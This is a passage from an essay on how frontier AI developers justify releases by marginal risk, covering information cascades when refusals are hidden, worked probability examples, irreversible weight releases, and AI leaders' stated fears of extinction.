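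In *Marginal Risk is BS*, David Krueger, founder of the nonprofit Evitable, compares AI developers to virus laboratories. He argues that if poor security gives one laboratory a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a second, equally insecure laboratory does not excuse the first. He also notes that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. Dividing an unacceptable risk of human extinction by ten probably won't make it acceptable.

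One reader objected that this arithmetic fails when the total risk is very high, and Krueger agreed. In the reader's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. With two developers, the risk of extinction is 86.4%. A third raises it by less than three percentage points, to 89.3%. A new developer can therefore most easily justify itself by its small marginal risk when the overall danger is greatest, which is a good reason not to decide on a release by marginal risk alone.

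Small increases also add up faster when more companies make them. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total rises by about ten points a month. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline like OpenAI's would show this rise, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently say whether they compared a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

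The argument may not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. No single mine could have prevented his illness by taking precautions, but some courts would still hold each one liable.

### When nobody sees the refusals

Banks could see that a rival had bought a security but usually not what its analysts had found. AI developers can see more, because they can test a rival's released model and read the safety report published with it. In the three-firm example, the third firm launched despite an "unsafe" result because two rivals had launched. If it had also tested a rival's product and found the same problem, its estimate of the chance of harm would have returned to 10%, and it would not have launched.

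How much developers learn in practice is less certain. Williams and colleagues warn that companies' reports may be incomplete, exaggerate what a model can do, or use methods that outsiders can't compare. Outside testing may not reveal all of a model's safeguards. Developers can be unsure even about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model's capabilities required them.

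Rivals cannot test a model that its developer decides not to release. OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but another company might quietly drop a release or keep a model for its own staff. Ziosi and colleagues say that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, although developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. Rivals may therefore see most decisions to go ahead but few decisions to stop.

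This can greatly change the three-firm example, in which each test was right 70% of the time and firms launched only if the chance of harm was below 5%. One measure of the change is the chance that the fifth firm would launch an unsafe product regardless of its own test result.

If firms can see refusals, there are two ways to reach that point:

- The first two firms both get misleading "safe" results and launch. The chance of this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.
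- The first firm launches and the second refuses, so their results cancel, and then the third and fourth both launch. The chance of this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.9%.

The total is 10.9%. Any other sequence either leaves the fifth firm relying on its own test or leads it to refuse.

Now suppose firms see only launches and infer nothing when another firm doesn't launch. A firm that has seen fewer than two launches still follows its own test, but after two launches it goes ahead despite an "unsafe" result, however many firms refused in between. The fifth firm therefore disregards its own test if at least two of the first four get misleading results. The chance that none of them does is 0.7⁴, or 24.0%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or 41.2%. That leaves 34.8%, more than three times as high as before.

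The problem gets worse with more firms. If refusals are hidden, the chance reaches 85% by the eleventh firm, because two of the ten earlier firms are very likely to have received a misleading result. If refusals are visible, it never exceeds 11.4%. One benefit of hiding refusals is that a single mistaken refusal no longer stops every firm from launching a safe product.

A careful firm would also consider which rivals had not launched. If the fifth firm knew that four rivals had tested similar products and only two had launched, it could infer two "unsafe" results. These would cancel the two "safe" ones and return the chance of harm to 10%, so the firm would follow its own test. But a developer may not know how many rivals had a model ready, or whether a missing release reflects danger, high costs or poor performance. Banks had the same difficulty interpreting JPMorgan's small CDO business.

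### Mistakes that no price reveals

Investors who were pessimistic about subprime mortgages could bet against them through the ABX index, and when it eventually fell, every bank could see that the market expected losses. No traded price tracks the risk of an AI catastrophe. A contract that paid out after a catastrophe would be hard to sell, because the buyer might not be alive to collect. AI companies' share prices mostly reflect expected profits, so a release that brings in revenue can raise them even if it also makes a catastrophe more likely.

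Goldman noticed trouble early because it valued its mortgage holdings every day. A developer whose model has a hidden flaw may record no loss until the flaw causes harm. Reports of smaller incidents are probably the closest substitute for daily valuations. But Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing public databases rely on voluntary reports, whereas some other industries require reporting, and that the databases' records are hard to combine. AI developers that follow others' risk decisions could therefore stay wrong for longer than banks that do the same.

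Developers have an advantage over banks once someone notices a problem. Most of the strongest models run on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can withdraw a dangerous model from all its customers. The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026 showed that this is possible. A bank that had lost confidence in its super senior tranches in August 2007 still had to find a buyer to get rid of them. But withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done, and it may not help if somebody has stolen a copy.

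Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. The developers can't recall the copies. Trying to remove dangerous knowledge before publication doesn't fully solve the problem, because current methods mostly suppress the knowledge rather than erasing it, and Ziosi and colleagues report that determined users can restore it with further training.

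The fragility of information cascades therefore helps less here. A single public test can stop the next developer from copying a mistaken decision to release model weights, but it can't undo earlier releases. If companies had each released weights because they took the others' releases as evidence of safety, they could not retrieve those weights even by acting together.

Published weights also make the marginal-risk argument somewhat stronger for misuse. A rival can later repair the safeguards on a hosted model, so a developer that weakens its own in response may end up offering the most dangerous model. An unguarded model whose weights are public will remain available. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, the company may adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. This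 reasoning is safer when the less secure model can't be withdrawn, but the developer still has to be right that the two models are equally capable.

### Leaders who say the danger is grave

UBS's staff bought more super senior tranches because they thought the tranches were safe, whereas several people who have built or run AI companies have described the technology as extremely dangerous and continued to develop it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* collects some of their statements. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked for his probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, and answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

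Some of these statements are many years old, and the men who made them may have changed their minds. But Amodei, who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%, still seemed worried in November 2026, when he delayed his company's next model.

Leaders of AI companies have given several reasons for continuing to develop AI. Amodei emphasised that, by his estimate, there was a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. In June 2025 Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

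Others think their participation makes a good outcome more likely. One reader of *Marginal Risk is BS* said this was the real reason people worked on advanced AI, and that Krueger had attacked an argument they didn't rely on. Krueger replied that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, not particular people's reasons for their work.

Many companies can enter a race because each believes it is safer than its rivals. Suppose the heads of five developers each put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if their own company leads and 20% if a rival does. Each then has a reason to compete. But they can't all be the safest, and if the race raises the chance to 25%, competing has made things worse by their own standards. They compete because they distrust one another, and none has treated a rival's release as evidence of safety, as a firm in a cascade would.

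It is hard to know how sincere AI executives are about their fears. They usually state them in public, whereas Mozilo criticised Countrywide's loans in private emails. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that in 2015, warning that AI could end the world helped some people attract attention and tens of millions of dollars. Researchers tested bankers' beliefs by looking at the homes they bought, but this would not work well for AI executives. Someone who expects human extinction can't protect himself by selling his house or shares, so a sincere pessimist and someone who merely repeats the warning may invest in much the same way.

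If the leaders mean what they say, they already know they may be taking a terrible risk, so a new estimate that AI is dangerous would do less to stop them than good evidence about the tranches might have done at UBS. But they also have a strong personal reason to want the race to slow down, because a catastrophe could kill them too.

Krueger compares this situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best if they all cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the others. AI developers' leaders who truly feared extinction might hold back if they were confident that every rival would do the same, but leaders who privately put the danger at 0.1% might go ahead even then, whatever they had said in public.
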